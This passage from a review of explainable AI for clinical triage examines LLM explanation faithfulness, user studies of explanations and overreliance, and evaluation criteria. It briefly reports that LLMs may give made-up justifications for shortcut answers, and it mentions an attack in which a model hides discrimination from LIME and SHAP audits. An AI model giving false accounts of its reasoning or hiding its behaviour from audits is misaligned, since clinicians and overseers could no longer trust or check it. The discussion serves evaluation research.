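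*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* fairly objects that tests of this kind depend on hints changing the model's answer, which happens less often as models get better at ignoring hints. The tests also can't measure how well a model explains ordinary answers, which depend on the facts of the case.

### The clinical study and the 23.3% figure

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested ordinary answers by giving six LLMs 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a patient description and five possible answers. Each LLM answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its choice, usually five. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as causal if the answer changed.

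Only 23.3% of the listed concepts passed. The average score was 0.212 when the LLM's original answer was correct and 0.398 when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues take this to mean that LLMs often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then make up a plausible justification. They compare the LLMs to a student who has memorized that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium.

That may be true of some answers, but the scores don't show it. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever at least three of its five typical findings are present, and lists every finding it counted. If a patient has all five, removing any one leaves four, so the diagnosis stays the same and the model scores 0. If another patient has exactly three, removing any one changes the diagnosis and the model scores 1. Both explanations are equally accurate. The score measures how much evidence the model had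 beyond what it needed for the diagnosis, and a model usually has more of this extra evidence on the easy cases that it gets right.

The other results fit this explanation equally well. Scores were lowest on easy questions, where the model MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 0.035, compared with 0.382 on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing one concept can leave redundant cues in the text, and suggest removing several concepts together in future work. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) provides further evidence that single removals miss a lot. Its Shapley-based scores, which use many joint removals, clearly beat leave-one-out on all three measures of faithfulness.

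Some of the answers would also have changed without any removal. If a model picks one answer in 80% of runs and another in 20%, two runs on the identical question disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Bolla and colleagues report no control for this, but they did ask GPT-4o mini to reword each question while keeping every clinical detail. Their results for the rewordings can serve as a rough comparison:

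| Model | Answer changed after removing a listed concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, a harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason did. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because rewording alters more of the text than removing a reason does. But instability could easily explain much of the difference between correct and incorrect answers, since models tend to answer less consistently on questions they get wrong. It could also explain why scores were higher on questions where a model's answers varied between runs. Instability can make the LLMs look worse as well as better, because some of the 23.3% may be concepts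 that only seemed to matter.

The paper's worked example has both problems. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and three of its five concepts counted as causal. Two of them, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions the model drew and don't appear in the case as quoted, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. One of the three rewordings of this question also changed the model's answer.

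In the same study, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their listed concepts. Bolla and colleagues take this as a warning against trusting a consensus. But each model's lists from different runs overlapped by only 3% to 13%. The low overlap between models is therefore weak evidence of differences between them, and some of it may come from different wording for the same finding.

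The study does support the narrower conclusion that an officer who discovers one of the listed findings is wrong shouldn't assume the recommendation depended on it.

### Joint removals and predictions by people

Suppose two models diagnose an 85-year-old patient and list the same five findings as their reasons. One counts the findings, but the other considers only the patient's age, which it doesn't list. Removing all five findings together would distinguish the models, because only the first model's diagnosis would change.

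| Change to the case | Model that counts findings | Model that uses age |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one listed finding | same answer | same answer |
| Remove all the listed findings | different answer | same answer |
| Keep only the listed findings | same answer | answer may change |

*ReSS* (2026) describes tests of this kind for models that reason about tables of data. The researchers set every feature that the reasoning mentions to "unknown", ask the model again, and measure how accurate the new answers are. They then do the same with the features that the reasoning doesn't mention. Checking whether the model still gives its original answer would be a better test of the explanation, because an officer also needs to know why the model gave a wrong answer.

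Removing the listed findings together deletes a lot of text, so the test needs controls. Researchers should ask the unchanged question several times to see how often the answer varies, and should remove an equal number of findings that the model didn't list. If removing the listed findings changes the answer in 60% of cases and removing the others changes it in 55%, the listed findings affect the answer little more than the others do. Exam questions are a poor choice for this test because, if a published question was in the training data, the model may reproduce the answer without using the findings.

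Removing the listed findings together would show whether they mattered, but not whether a reader can use the stated reasons to predict what the model will do. To test that, researchers could show officers a note and the LLM's recommendation, with either the LLM's stated reasons, a computed attribution, or nothing more. The officers would then predict what the LLM would recommend for an altered note, for example one in which the ECG is normal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used LLMs to make the predictions, but busy clinicians may get more or less from the same text than LLMs do.

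The result would depend largely on which altered notes were used. Some should change two findings at once, because stated reasons can describe how findings combine, which a list of scores can't do. Others should change only a detail that no clinician would give as a reason, such as the glasses or the officer's first guess. If the stated reasons did better on the medical findings but failed on these details, an officer could ask the LLM about the findings, but the software would still have to test those details by changing them.

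## Does showing explanations improve decisions?

Even an accurate explanation of the model may not help an officer make better decisions than the recommendation alone would. Researchers can test this by showing the explanation to some people and only the recommendation to others. They need to report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, because an average can hide an increase in overreliance.

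Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models were much more accurate than the people in many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations help. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's advice and explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. People could have gained that much just by following the model some of the time.

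### Highlighted words

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which people and the model were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, with advice from a model that classified 42 of them correctly. Others answered 20 law-school admission test questions, with advice from a model that answered 13 correctly. The models were versions of RoBERTa, which is much smaller than today's LLMs. In each task, one group saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence, while other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME scored highest.

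Highlighting the words that supported the model's recommendation made no significant difference to accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and the model's confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlights. The model alone was right 84% of the time, so people and model together did better than either alone, with or without highlights.

The average combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations of the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, however, they raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's errors on books easy to spot and learned to rely on it less, since they received feedback after every review. These results for the model's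 errors are based on very few items, because the model was wrong about only 8 reviews in each set and 7 law-school questions.

To discourage blind acceptance, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words supporting each side whenever the model's confidence was below about 89%. People then agreed with the less confident recommendations less often, but they weren't significantly more accurate. This may be partly because the model was right about 18 of the 25 reviews below the threshold, which made up half of the total. People who became more skeptical of all 25 were bound to reject some good advice, and nothing on the screen showed which 7 recommendations were wrong.

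One of the researchers also picked a short, convincing phrase by hand for each side of each review. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found these phrases useful, compared with 38% for LIME's explanations, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. A researcher also wrote the law-school explanations, including an argument for every wrong option. These explanations had no connection to the model, so the harm they did is evidence about persuasive writing and only weak evidence about attributions.

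### Errors that are easy to see

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people skip checking an AI system's answer when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted, as in Fok and Weld's example. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

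In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the path, and an exploratory analysis found that they were also more accurate. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, which suggests that they check more carefully when more money is at stake.

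If the same holds for clinical notes, highlights should help little with a three-sentence triage note, because the officer can read the whole note almost as quickly as the highlights. They might help more with a patient's ten-page history.

In a maze, though, a wrong path always crosses a wall, so people can see the error, whereas a highlight on "chest pain at rest" looks the same whether or not the referral is right. In one small study, the researchers made the error still more obvious by coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. The researchers could add the color because they knew where the errors were, but a clinic that knew this about its triage model could correct the recommendation instead.

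### Evidence for and against an answer

Source documents sometimes contain a passage that contradicts the answer. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pointing out such passages helps, in a preregistered experiment with 30 people. Participants read answers to questions alongside the source documents and decided whether to use each of 35 sentences as written. For 15 sentences, the documents contained only supporting evidence. For the other 20, they also contained a contradiction, and the correct decision was to leave the sentence out.

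| What participants saw | Correct decisions on contested sentences |
|---|---|
| The documents, with no highlights | 27.9% |
| Supporting passages highlighted | 23.4% |
| Supporting and contradicting passages highlighted | 51.9% |

Highlighting both kinds of passage more than doubled accuracy compared with highlighting only the supporting ones. Accuracy on the uncontested sentences was also higher, at 85.8%, so people weren't just rejecting everything. Chu and colleagues suspect that supporting highlights alone make people think they have seen all the relevant evidence. The fall from 27.9% to 23.4% fits that idea but could easily be due to chance.

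The gain would probably be smaller with a real system, because human annotators chose the highlights, which therefore contained no mistakes. Chu and colleagues' own software found 87.8% of the contradictions in its test set, most of which annotators had written for the purpose, and 18 of the 24 that occurred naturally. A reader who expects every contradiction to be highlighted in red may be overconfident when the software misses one. Even with perfect highlights, people still used almost half of the contested sentences.

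Fact-checking is closer to the officer's task, because there is a recommendation to accept or question. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with an LLM's verdict on whether each was true. Half of the verdicts were right. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research, and all could click to open two evidence documents. One group saw no explanation beyond the verdict and the LLM's certainty, another saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the LLM's level of certainty.

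| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% | 3.32 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% | 3.88 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% | 3.80 |

People rated both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, but neither kind significantly changed how often they used right or wrong verdicts. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because each group made only about 276 decisions on wrong verdicts, too few to reliably detect a change of 5 percentage points.

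People who had an explanation opened less of the evidence and still decided about equally well, so the explanations may have saved them some effort. The evidence's own contribution is harder to determine because every group had access to it. If people without an explanation made up for it by reading the documents, the experiment would find no difference in how well the groups decided, even if explanations help people who have no other information.

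The reasons given for the LLM's certainty resembled feature attributions written out in prose. The software found pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that influenced the LLM's certainty, and the LLM then described them. For a claim that windmills never generate the energy used to build them, one reason was that "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim. Some participants found explanations of this kind contradictory or confusing, and a phrase that affects a model's output may not be useful to the reader.

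People pay more attention to an explanation that plainly states a weakness. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more, then asked again after adding truthful information about each answer's sources or gaps. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons beforehand and in 165 afterwards. The added text sometimes said that the weaker answer had no traceable origin, which made the better one easy to identify. The workers also judged only trust and did not use the answers to make a decision.

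### Citations that seem to support the answer

Physicians also change their minds when the evidence looks good. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering alone, each physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before an LLM replies. The physicians judged whether each passage cited by CORA supported its answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

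The most informative cases are the 219 in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| Case | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

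When a citation seemed supportive, physicians were much more likely to correct their own errors but also much less likely to resist CORA's errors. Chanda and colleagues emphasize the danger of the second effect. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Physicians gave up 15 correct answers after judging such passages supportive.

Physicians also often relied on CORA too little. It was right in 121 of 144 cases with apparent support (84%) and 50 of 75 without it (67%). Always switching to CORA's answer would have been right in 171 of the 219 cases, while the physicians were right in 141. They failed to adopt a correct answer 61 times and abandoned a correct answer 17 times. Apparent support was a useful signal because CORA was right more often when it was present, but its absence made physicians more skeptical than CORA's record justified. This balance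 would shift with a less accurate system, and these were exam questions for which the search had found enough relevant material.

The study also doesn't establish whether the citations caused physicians to switch. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answers may have judged the passages more generously. No physician saw CORA's answer without citations, and all had a second chance at each question, which might have raised accuracy on its own. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and cite earlier work in which even random citations increased people's trust in an LLM's answers.

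### Placebo explanations

A random citation is a kind of placebo because it looks like an explanation but contains no information about the case. If it works as well as a real citation, the real one's content can't be the reason the real one works. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues described how people can respond to an empty justification without thinking about its content.

An LLM can turn SHAP scores for an electricity forecast into prose, and explanations of this kind earned high grades in *From XAI to Stories*. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used placebos to test them. The readers were also LLMs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made 2,730 judgments about forecasts in five experiments, with and without the prose. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

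| Task | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of a forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the experiment with placebos | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how a forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the size of an error after seeing five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize forecasts from normal data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize forecasts from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

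With placebo prose, which was written for a different week's forecast, the LLMs were right 45.8% of the time. This was not significantly different from their accuracy with real prose or with none. Across all the experiments, prose significantly changed accuracy only on corrupted data, where it lowered accuracy from 30% to 15%.

The estimates of error size are weak evidence against explanations. The LLMs chose among four sizes, and 29 of the 60 forecasts had a medium error. Answering "medium" every time would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the LLMs were in any condition of the first two experiments. They probably had too little information to do the task, in which case no explanation could have helped much. In most of the comparisons, both groups also had the SHAP scores, so these comparisons tested the value of adding prose to an attribution. The first experiment also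 tested the scores themselves. Accuracy was 35.8% without them and 38.3% with them, but the difference wasn't significant.

Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that prose makes readers more confident regardless of its content, but the evidence for this is weak. Confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale with real prose and to 3.90 with the placebo, though the second increase was not quite statistically significant. Adding prose to the scores and accuracy figures didn't significantly raise confidence in the first experiment and made no difference in the next two.

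The result on corrupted data is more worrying. The researchers had altered the records of past electricity use to be too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, and the prose described the model's use of these false numbers as though nothing were wrong. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still reassure a reader who ought to be suspicious. At Penda, the equivalent would be an ECG result entered in the wrong patient's record. An accurate explanation would attribute the referral to the abnormal ECG, which might make the officer less likely to ask whose ECG it was.

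LLMs may not respond to explanations as people do. In the HD-RL research, an LLM did well with cues that barely helped people. But the main pattern resembles what Bansal and colleagues found with people on two of their three tasks: with prose, the LLMs called forecasts reliable more often, whether the data were normal (98.3% against 95.0%) or corrupted (85% against 70%).

For human readers, too, how good an explanation seems can differ from how useful it is. People preferred the hand-picked highlights in the review experiment and the written reasons in the fact-checking one, but neither significantly improved their decisions. Sun, whose thesis includes the fact-checking experiment, treats usefulness as something researchers must measure separately from faithfulness and plausibility.

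### Concepts that the reader can correct

A model can also base its answer on a short list of concepts that people understand. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which of these concepts are present in the input, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Displaying these predictions is therefore faithful to the last step by design, but it doesn't show how the model detected each concept.

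Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models with 705 people across two tasks that differ in familiarity. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with help from concepts such as time pressure and a request to reply. In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, using features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

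| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts didn't significantly improve overall accuracy compared with showing only the answer. When the model was wrong about an email, however, people were right 68% of the time with the concepts and 55% without them. Their accuracy on the other emails can't have fallen much, since their overall accuracy was slightly higher. This is the kind of improvement a clinic would want, but each person saw only two emails that the model got wrong, the difference was barely significant, and the bird study found no significant improvement of this kind.

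Some participants could change the concepts and see the model's answer update. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, so they were mostly correcting real errors. About a third of these participants never changed anything. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The people who made changes may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues point out that leaving out the inactive participants made no such difference with emails.

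The telephone triage system that answers a guideline's yes-or-no questions could allow the same kind of correction. If it wrongly answered that a patient had no chest pain, the nurse could change the answer and see the new recommendation. An ordinary attribution might show her that the sentence about chest pain had a low score, but it would not let her correct the misreading.

### Which differences between the experiments matter

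The more promising results on wrong answers come from displays that could reveal a problem, such as a contradicting passage, a path through a wall or a concept that the reader could see was wrong. Displays that only supported the recommendation mostly had no clear effect or encouraged acceptance whether or not the model was right. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets a person check the answer. The experiments differ in other ways, though, that could also account for the pattern:

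| Experiment | Who decided | How often the model was right | Source of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews | Crowd workers | 84% | LIME or a researcher |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Crowd workers | 80% | A simulation |
| Chu and colleagues | Crowd workers | 15 of 35 sentences uncontested | Human annotators |
| Warren and colleagues | Crowd workers | 50% | An LLM, with small edits |
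| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians | About 87% | Passages found by CORA |
| Bogani and colleagues | Crowd workers | 80% | The model's own concepts |

The two experiments with the largest improvements, on mazes and contested sentences, used explanations without mistakes. Real software makes mistakes, and the experiments that used it found smaller effects or none. These results don't separate the benefit of showing contrary evidence from the benefit of that evidence always being correct.

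Expertise could make explanations more useful or less useful. A crowd worker may not know that glasses are irrelevant to chest pain, while a clinician would notice immediately if the screen highlighted them. But a clinician may already know enough to judge the case without help. The only experiment with professionals didn't assign the explanations at random.

The model's accuracy matters too, because people look harder for errors when they expect to find them. A fact-checking system that is wrong half the time may make everyone suspicious, whether or not it gives explanations. At Penda, where most of the red alerts were sound, an officer who had seen many sound alerts in a row may have stopped looking for wrong ones.

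None of these experiments separated errors that came from relying on an irrelevant detail, such as a patient's glasses, from errors that came from giving too much weight to a relevant one, such as mild chest pain. If nearly all the errors in an experiment are of the second kind, it could find no benefit from showing attributions even if they are very good at exposing reliance on irrelevant details.

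### A trial that would settle it

To test whether faithfulness itself improves decisions, researchers would have to compare faithful attributions, unfaithful attributions and no attributions on the same recommendations. The review experiment came close by comparing LIME's highlights with hand-picked phrases, but nobody measured how faithful either set was. Li and Yin compared invented scores with real ones, but they had adjusted the invented scores to steer people towards a better answer.

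A better trial could use a triage model that researchers had trained to refer patients who wear glasses. They would know one of its bad reasons in advance and could confirm its effect on each note by changing only that detail. All the officers would see the same 60 notes, with the same recommendations and confidence. The model would be right about 40. Of its 20 errors, 10 would come from the glasses and 10 from giving too much weight to a relevant symptom. The researchers would assign each officer at random to one of four displays:

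- **No highlights:** the recommendation and confidence only.
- **Faithful highlights:** the two sentences whose removal together changes the model's output most.
- **Plausible highlights:** the two sentences that clinicians most often choose as reasons for the recommendation, without knowing how the model works.
- **Placebo highlights:** two sentences chosen at random.

All three sets of highlights would carry the same label, so that officers couldn't tell them apart by the wording, and the researchers would explain the deception afterwards. Each officer should see only one kind, because someone who noticed that some highlights were random might start to ignore them all. The researchers would also need to choose notes in which the faithful and plausible highlights fall on different sentences. In a note that mentions chest pain and an abnormal ECG, both would fall on the same sentences, and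 the trial couldn't compare them.

If faithfulness helps, officers who see faithful highlights should reject more of the referrals caused by glasses than officers in any other group, without rejecting more of the right recommendations. They should do no better on the other errors, because the faithful highlights would look sensible there. If all three kinds of highlights increased acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by about the same amount, what was highlighted would matter less than whether there were highlights at all. If the plausible highlights led to the best decisions overall, they would have helped officers find the relevant parts of the note, whether or not the model had used those parts.

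Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose officers accept 50% of the referrals caused by glasses when they see no highlights, and faithful highlights reduce this to 40%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 390 independent decisions per group. But decisions by the same officer aren't independent, because some officers accept more advice than others. If each officer sees ten such referrals and the correlation between their decisions is a modest 0.1, the trial would need about 740 decisions per group. That is about 75 officers per group and 300 in total, roughly three times as many as in the Penda trial. By comparison, Chanda and colleagues based their estimate of how well physicians resisted wrong advice on 48 decisions.

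Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment for citations. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages. The triage trial could include part of this design by adding a fifth group, whose screens would highlight evidence for and against the referral and label it as evidence. If that group made the best decisions, a clinic could help its officers without first working out how to measure what the model used.

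## Which evaluation criteria apply to text-based decision support

A trial with 300 officers is too expensive to repeat every time a developer changes the highlights, so developers also need cheaper tests that rule out bad explanations early. Researchers in explainable AI have proposed dozens of these tests. Most come from work on images and tabular data, and some make little sense for an LLM that reads a clinical note and may answer differently each time.

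### Real tasks, simplified tasks and tests without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, or part of it, with the explanation.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without expertise, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
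- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody takes part. Researchers compute a measure that stands in for quality, such as the length of the explanation or the area under a deletion curve.

Chanda and colleagues' experiment with physicians is application-grounded, although it simplified the task by using exam questions. The beer-review task in Bansal and colleagues' experiment is human-grounded. The Penda trial involved real clinicians and patients, but it tested the whole tool rather than the effect of explaining its advice.

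Doshi-Velez and Kim think computed measures are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation. Researchers have rarely followed that order. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing. Another 22% included a study with people, but only 23% of those studies used domain experts, or about one paper in 20 overall. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found application-grounded tests rare in language processing too, because they take a lot of time and each result covers only one application. Sarpong and Commey still call them rare in 2026.

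For the human-grounded level, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks. People can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The first task measures preference, and the HD-RL experiment showed that people can prefer cues that barely help them. The other two measure understanding. For example, an officer who understood the model's output on the triage note would say that the model would stop recommending an urgent referral only if both the chest pain and the abnormal ECG were removed from the note.

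### Feeling that one understands

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) separates the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Independent researchers judge goodness by checking the explanation against a list of qualities such as clarity and precision. Users report their satisfaction after working with the system, by rating statements about whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete, is useful for their goals and lets them judge when to trust the system.

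Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement belonged in the satisfaction scale, and dropped one that many found confusing. They then had eight volunteers use the scale to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of significance with so few raters. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The scale can therefore probably detect a badly written explanation, but the experiment didn't test fluent but false explanations, which should worry a clinic most.

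Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, so measuring whether they do understand requires a separate test. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) mentions direct tests of knowledge and a study in which participants gave reasons why an AI system might fail. Asking for such reasons would suit Penda, since an officer who understands AI Consult should be able to say that it may misread local abbreviations. The same paper argues that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified, so a rise in average trust isn't a success in itself.

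Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, distinguish satisfaction, comprehension and team performance, and cite earlier work in which neither subjective ratings nor tests of understanding predicted team performance well. Lukassen and colleagues report that research by Shymanski et al. also found users were as satisfied with placebos as with explanations they could act on. A clinic should still test comprehension before decisions, because if officers can't work out from the highlights what the model will do, any improvement in their decisions must have another cause.

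### Twelve properties of a good explanation

Nauta and colleagues' main contribution is a list of twelve properties, which they call the Co-12 because every name begins with "Co". They argue that researchers should measure several of them, since an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. But 73 of the papers they reviewed measured only one, often coherence. The table adapts the list to the triage system.

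| Property | Does it carry over to text? | Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: the explanation is true to the model | Yes, for stated changes to the input | Plant a rule that controls the recommendation | The planted phrase gets a low score |
| Completeness: it covers all of the model's behaviour | Needs changing for free-text output | Score each part of the advice separately | The highlights explain the referral but not the prescription |
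| Consistency: identical inputs get identical explanations | Needs changing, because replies vary | Repeat the attribution on the same note | The top sentence changes when the officer reopens the record |
| Continuity: similar inputs get similar explanations | Needs changing: similar in meaning, not spelling | Reword the note and keep its clinical content | A finding's score collapses although the recommendation stays the same |
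| Contrastivity: it separates the outcome from alternatives | Yes, if the alternative is known | Compare the urgent referral with the officer's own plan | Both get the same highlights |
| Covariate complexity: people can understand the features | Needs changing: single words may mean little | Ask what each highlighted feature says about the patient | "No" and "pain" have separate scores |
| Compactness: it is short | Needs changing for long documents | Set a word limit, then delete text outside the highlights | An unhighlighted sentence reverses the recommendation |
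| Composition: the format is clear | Yes | Ask officers what a highlight means | They mistake an attribution for medical evidence |
| Confidence: its probabilities are accurate | Needs changing: repeated replies can agree and be wrong | Compare stated certainty with results | Advice marked 90% certain is right 70% of the time |
| Context: it fits the user's needs | Yes | Watch officers use it during consultations | It answers a question only a developer would ask |
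| Coherence: it agrees with what people already believe | Matters little as a goal, but useful as a warning sign | Compare notes where the model uses good and bad reasons | The highlights look equally sensible on both |
| Controllability: the user can influence it | Yes, for correcting facts | Let officers correct a misreading and run the model again | They keep editing until the highlights confirm their own view |

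Nauta and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness". One of their checks is to randomize the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes, but Penda couldn't do this without access to GPT-4o's weights. It would be more practical for Penda to plant a rule in the prompt, such as an instruction to recommend an urgent referral whenever a note contains "seen in room 4". If the phrase does control the output, the attribution method should give it the highest score. Failing this test would be a good reason to stop pursuing the method, but passing would be only modest evidence of correctness, because a model may follow an instruction differently from a habit it learned in training.

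Tests of this kind don't protect a clinic from a supplier that wants to hide how its model behaves. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on ordinary inputs but not on the unusual ones that LIME and one common version of SHAP create. The scores look harmless because they describe the model's behaviour on the unusual inputs.

### When the same note gets different highlights

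Consistency is a simple requirement for a model that always gives the same output, but an LLM's replies vary, so chance alone can change the order of the scores. Suppose the model recommends referral 80% of the time when the chest pain is removed from the triage note and 90% of the time when the glasses are removed. If the software computes leave-one-out scores from ten replies to each shortened note, the glasses will score higher than the chest pain about one time in six, and the two will tie about one time in five. With 100 replies to each, the glasses will score higher only about one time in 50.

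Storing the replies would only hide this variation. The test should therefore clear any stored replies, repeat the whole attribution perhaps 20 times, and count how often the displayed sentences change. If two sentences keep swapping places, the software should show them as tied.

Testing continuity requires a definition of "similar" that suits text. Adding "no" before "chest pain" changes a few characters and reverses the meaning, while "pain in the chest when resting" reports the same finding as "chest pain at rest" in different wording. The test should therefore use rewordings that a clinician has approved as equivalent. Nauta and colleagues also limit the requirement to inputs for which the model's response is nearly identical. This condition matters a lot for LLMs because harmless rewording often changed their answers in Bolla and colleagues' study. If rewording changes the recommendation,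 the model is at fault, and a faithful attribution should change too. The attribution is at fault if the probability stays near 0.9 while the score for chest pain drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

Software that always highlighted the first sentence would pass both tests perfectly, so stability is worth measuring only for an attribution that has already passed a test of faithfulness.

### Free-text advice and long documents

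Nauta and colleagues divide completeness into two parts. Reasoning-completeness, the extent to which an explanation describes the model's internal workings, matters little to an officer. Output-completeness, the extent to which an explanation accounts for the output, is harder to achieve when the output is a paragraph.

Suppose the model writes "Refer urgently and give aspirin", and the note includes the sentence "No known drug allergies". Deleting that sentence might leave the probability of a referral at 0.9, so its score for the referral would correctly be 0. But the model might then tell the officer to ask about allergies before giving aspirin. An officer who sees no highlight on the sentence could wrongly conclude that it didn't affect the advice. The software should score the referral and the prescription separately. This needs no extra calls to the model, because the software can check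 the same replies for both.

Explanations should be compact in a busy clinic because clinicians have little time to read them. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people became less satisfied as explanations grew more complex. Researchers often measure an explanation's length as a share of the input, which works badly for long documents. Highlighting 5% of a three-sentence note marks about one word, but in a ten-page history of 5,000 words it marks 250, which take about a minute to read in an 11-minute consultation. A fixed limit, such as 40 words, would be more sensible.

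A fixed limit also makes repetition a bigger problem. If the history mentions the chest pain in three places, highlighting all of them leaves less room for other findings. Deleting one copy at a time may also give each a score near zero. Treating all the copies as one feature solves both problems, provided the software can detect them. The clinic should then delete each sentence outside the highlights and count how often the recommendation changes, because an officer will assume that she can safely skip whatever isn't highlighted.

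### Alternatives, certainty and prior belief

For contrastivity, Nauta and colleagues suggest checking that the explanations for different outcomes differ. When there are only two outcomes, software can pass or fail this check for a trivial reason. The probabilities of "urgent" and "routine" add up to 1, so a sentence that scores 0.4 for one scores −0.4 for the other. The software passes if the screen shows the sign of each score, because the explanations are then opposites, and fails if it shows only the size, because they are then identical. The check is more useful with three or more outcomes, such as hospital now, the heart clinic next week and treatment for indigestion.

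Confidence can refer either to the recommendation or to the explanation. An LLM that gives the same recommendation in ten out of ten replies may still be wrong, since it could misread "FGC" every time. To test confidence in the recommendations, the clinic needs notes for which it knows the right answer. If the screen showed 90% confidence for 200 of them, about 180 of those recommendations should be right. Confidence in the explanation's scores depends on the number of replies. With ten per version, the chest pain's leave-one-out score of 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so displaying it as an exact figure would be misleading.

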